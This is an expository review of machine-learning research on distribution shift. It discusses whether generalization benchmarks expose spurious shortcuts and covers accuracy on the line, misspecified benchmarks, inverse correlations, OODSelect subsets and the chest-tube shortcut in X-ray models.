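The first term puts every classifier on the same line. If Δ is random, the second term is tiny, because in 10,000 dimensions the cosine is typically around 0.01. But if Δ weakens a feature that some classifiers use heavily, those classifiers lose much more accuracy than the others and fall off the line. Miller and colleagues discuss an adversary who picks Δ after seeing the classifiers. A new hospital where a shortcut stops working could have the same effect by accident.

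Tissue slides from the Camelyon17 dataset were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in their training data scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

Many researchers took the general pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Miller and colleagues were more careful, and said the field should not work only on accuracy within the training distribution.

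*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had earlier reached a similar result. It introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets for testing methods meant to generalize to new environments, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as these methods. Across four datasets, ordinary training averaged 81.9% accuracy, against 81.6% for the best published competing method on each, although it scored 2.3 points lower on PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

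Scores have since risen a lot, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that stronger pretraining may explain the gains. *An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test distributions, some of which combined several shifts. Simple alterations of the training images worked best overall.

### When a shift exposes a shortcut

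Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its test data. Such a benchmark can't show the value of avoiding spurious correlations. According to their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a useful test requires the spurious correlation to reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

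A hypothetical version of the colored digits shows why a small change isn't enough. One model predicts the label from shape and is right 75% of the time. Another predicts it from color and is right 90% of the time in training. A third picks shape or color at random for each image.

| Color matches label | Shape model | Mixed model | Color model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
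| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

At 80%, the color model is still the best, so a benchmark with this shift would favor relying on color. The ranking flips only below 75%. The threshold can be even lower if a model uses color only when a digit is too smudged to read. It would otherwise have to guess, so color helps as long as it matches more than half the time.

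Colored MNIST, the standard set of colored digits, contains the kind of shift causal theory warns about, because color matches the label for most images in two environments but for only 10% in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did badly in the third environment after training on the other two. Adding a training environment where color mostly matched the label didn't solve this, but adding one where color mostly didn't match brought the accuracies in different environments much closer together.

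Salaudeen and colleagues then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a suite drawn from real applications. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many of the image datasets showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers judged them misspecified. But they did find a problem with spurious correlations in CivilComments, the collection of online comments. They recommend prioritizing datasets without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets.

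However, accuracy on the line isn't a reliable sign that a benchmark is harmless. Suppose every model follows color on a random half of the images and shape on the rest, but one reads shapes correctly 60% of the time and another 80%. If color matches the label 90% of the time in training, their accuracies there are 75% and 85%. Where color matches only 10% of the time, they fall to 35% and 45%. The better model stays ahead, but a model that ignored color and read shapes equally well would score 80% in both settings. Models can therefore fall on a line because they differ in skill but rely equally on the shortcut. This undermines the claim that spurious correlations are rare, and a method that avoids them could still do better on a dataset with accuracy on the line.

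### Models that earlier studies missed

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too narrow a range of models. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every pretrained network, the classifiers with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital.

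The ordinary classifiers covered only a narrow range of accuracies, so Teney and colleagues trained 24,000 more with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. This made the falling trend clear, though a rising trend also appeared next to it. The falling trend disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes and pooled all the pretrained networks.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets, so their evidence isn't limited to those 24,000 classifiers, most of which arguably nobody would deploy. In the two cases they describe in most detail, the inverse correlation appeared without the penalty. One involves sorting the abstracts of scientific preprints from a later period into 172 categories. The other is Waterbirds, where an inverse correlation is less surprising because the dataset's designers reversed the link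 between birds and backgrounds.

Developers usually decide when to stop training and which model to keep by checking accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. In these cases, doing so leads them to discard the models that do best in the new environment.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Averages over a whole test set can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for them with a method called OODSelect:

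1. Train hundreds or thousands of models and measure their accuracy on familiar data.
2. Record which examples from the new environment each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with familiar accuracy. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
4. Check the correlation using models that played no part in the search.

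The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full test set | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
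| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset.

The method searches for subsets with a negative correlation, so finding one is unsurprising by itself. Checking the subsets on separate models rules out those that only fit peculiarities of the models used in the search. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets still showed the positive correlation.

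Better models can have lower accuracy on a subset covering 77% of the X-rays without being worse for 77% of patients, because the subset can include many images that every model gets right. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and every model gets the same 700 right. Of another 50, a weak model gets 30 right and a strong one gets 20. Of the last 250, the weak model gets 100 right and the strong one gets 200. The strong model is more accurate overall, at 92% to 83%, but less accurate on the first 750 images, at 96.0% to 97.3%. Although those 750 images make up three quarters of the test set, the strong model does worse on at most 50 of them.

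Wrong labels can also produce a negative correlation, even without a spurious feature. A model matches a wrong label only by making a mistake, and better models make fewer mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that accuracy on the most misclassified examples has a correlation near zero, but that check would miss wrong labels that many weak models happen to match. Their tests of vision-language models not trained on these tasks are more reassuring. On the selected subsets, these models' accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on the familiar data, whereas wrong labels should have lowered the better models' accuracy here too.

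There is some evidence that the subsets are medically meaningful. Models that improved overall did worse on X-rays from patients with pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged area around the heart. There was little information about what the chosen examples share in most of the other datasets. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, but this could be because every search used the same models and examples. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling, but the weaker "can be" in their conference abstract fits the evidence better.

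### How often P(Y|X) changes

Whether benchmarks are too mild also depends on which distributions change in them. *OoD Bench* (2022) describes PACS and VLCS as dominated by *diversity shift*, in which the new environment contains different kinds of images. Benchmarks designed to test changing correlations, such as Colored MNIST, came later. *NICO++* (2023) compares nine image datasets and presents its own as the best for evaluation because it has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. A lack of concept shift in image benchmarks is therefore partly a design choice, and provides little evidence of how common concept shift is elsewhere.

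Shortcuts can still fail when there is little concept shift. If the cows in the images are on beaches instead of pastures, P(Y|X) for the whole image can stay the same, but a network that relies on grass to recognize them still fails.

Tables of data about people are different because they leave out much of what determines the target. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of natural shift in five tabular datasets. Causal features would not necessarily have done better, because they had no advantage in Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks, and a cause's relation to the target can change if the table omits other causes. One such omitted cause could be a state's rules on who qualifies for public insurance. Recording those rules, or collecting some labels in the new state, would then help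 more than deleting columns.

### Mild tests or mild deployment?

Some of the benchmarks with accuracy on the line come from real applications. People do use old satellite images to train models for new ones, and they do move wildlife cameras. For shifts like these, choosing the most accurate model on familiar data seems to be good advice. Rankings of models can also survive much larger changes. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images made to differ as much as possible from the standard ImageNet collection. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. (This shows that good architectures stay good after retraining, which is less than showing that a trained model works in a new place.)

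Still, researchers picked these benchmarks from datasets that were available and had labels for the hospital, camera or year, not at random from the places where people use models. The proportion with accuracy on the line is therefore a poor estimate of how often shortcuts fail in deployment. Keeping only datasets without accuracy on the line would bias the estimate the other way. Those datasets are useful for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts, but not for estimating how often users need such a method.

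Testing a model at a representative sample of hospitals could still miss a serious failure. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after making the diagnosis. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung show a tube. A model that only detects tubes would find 80% of the cases at each hospital, so comparing hospitals would not reveal the problem. It would miss all the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. To find this failure, someone has to know that a tube means the patient has already been treated, and test the model on X-rays taken before treatment.
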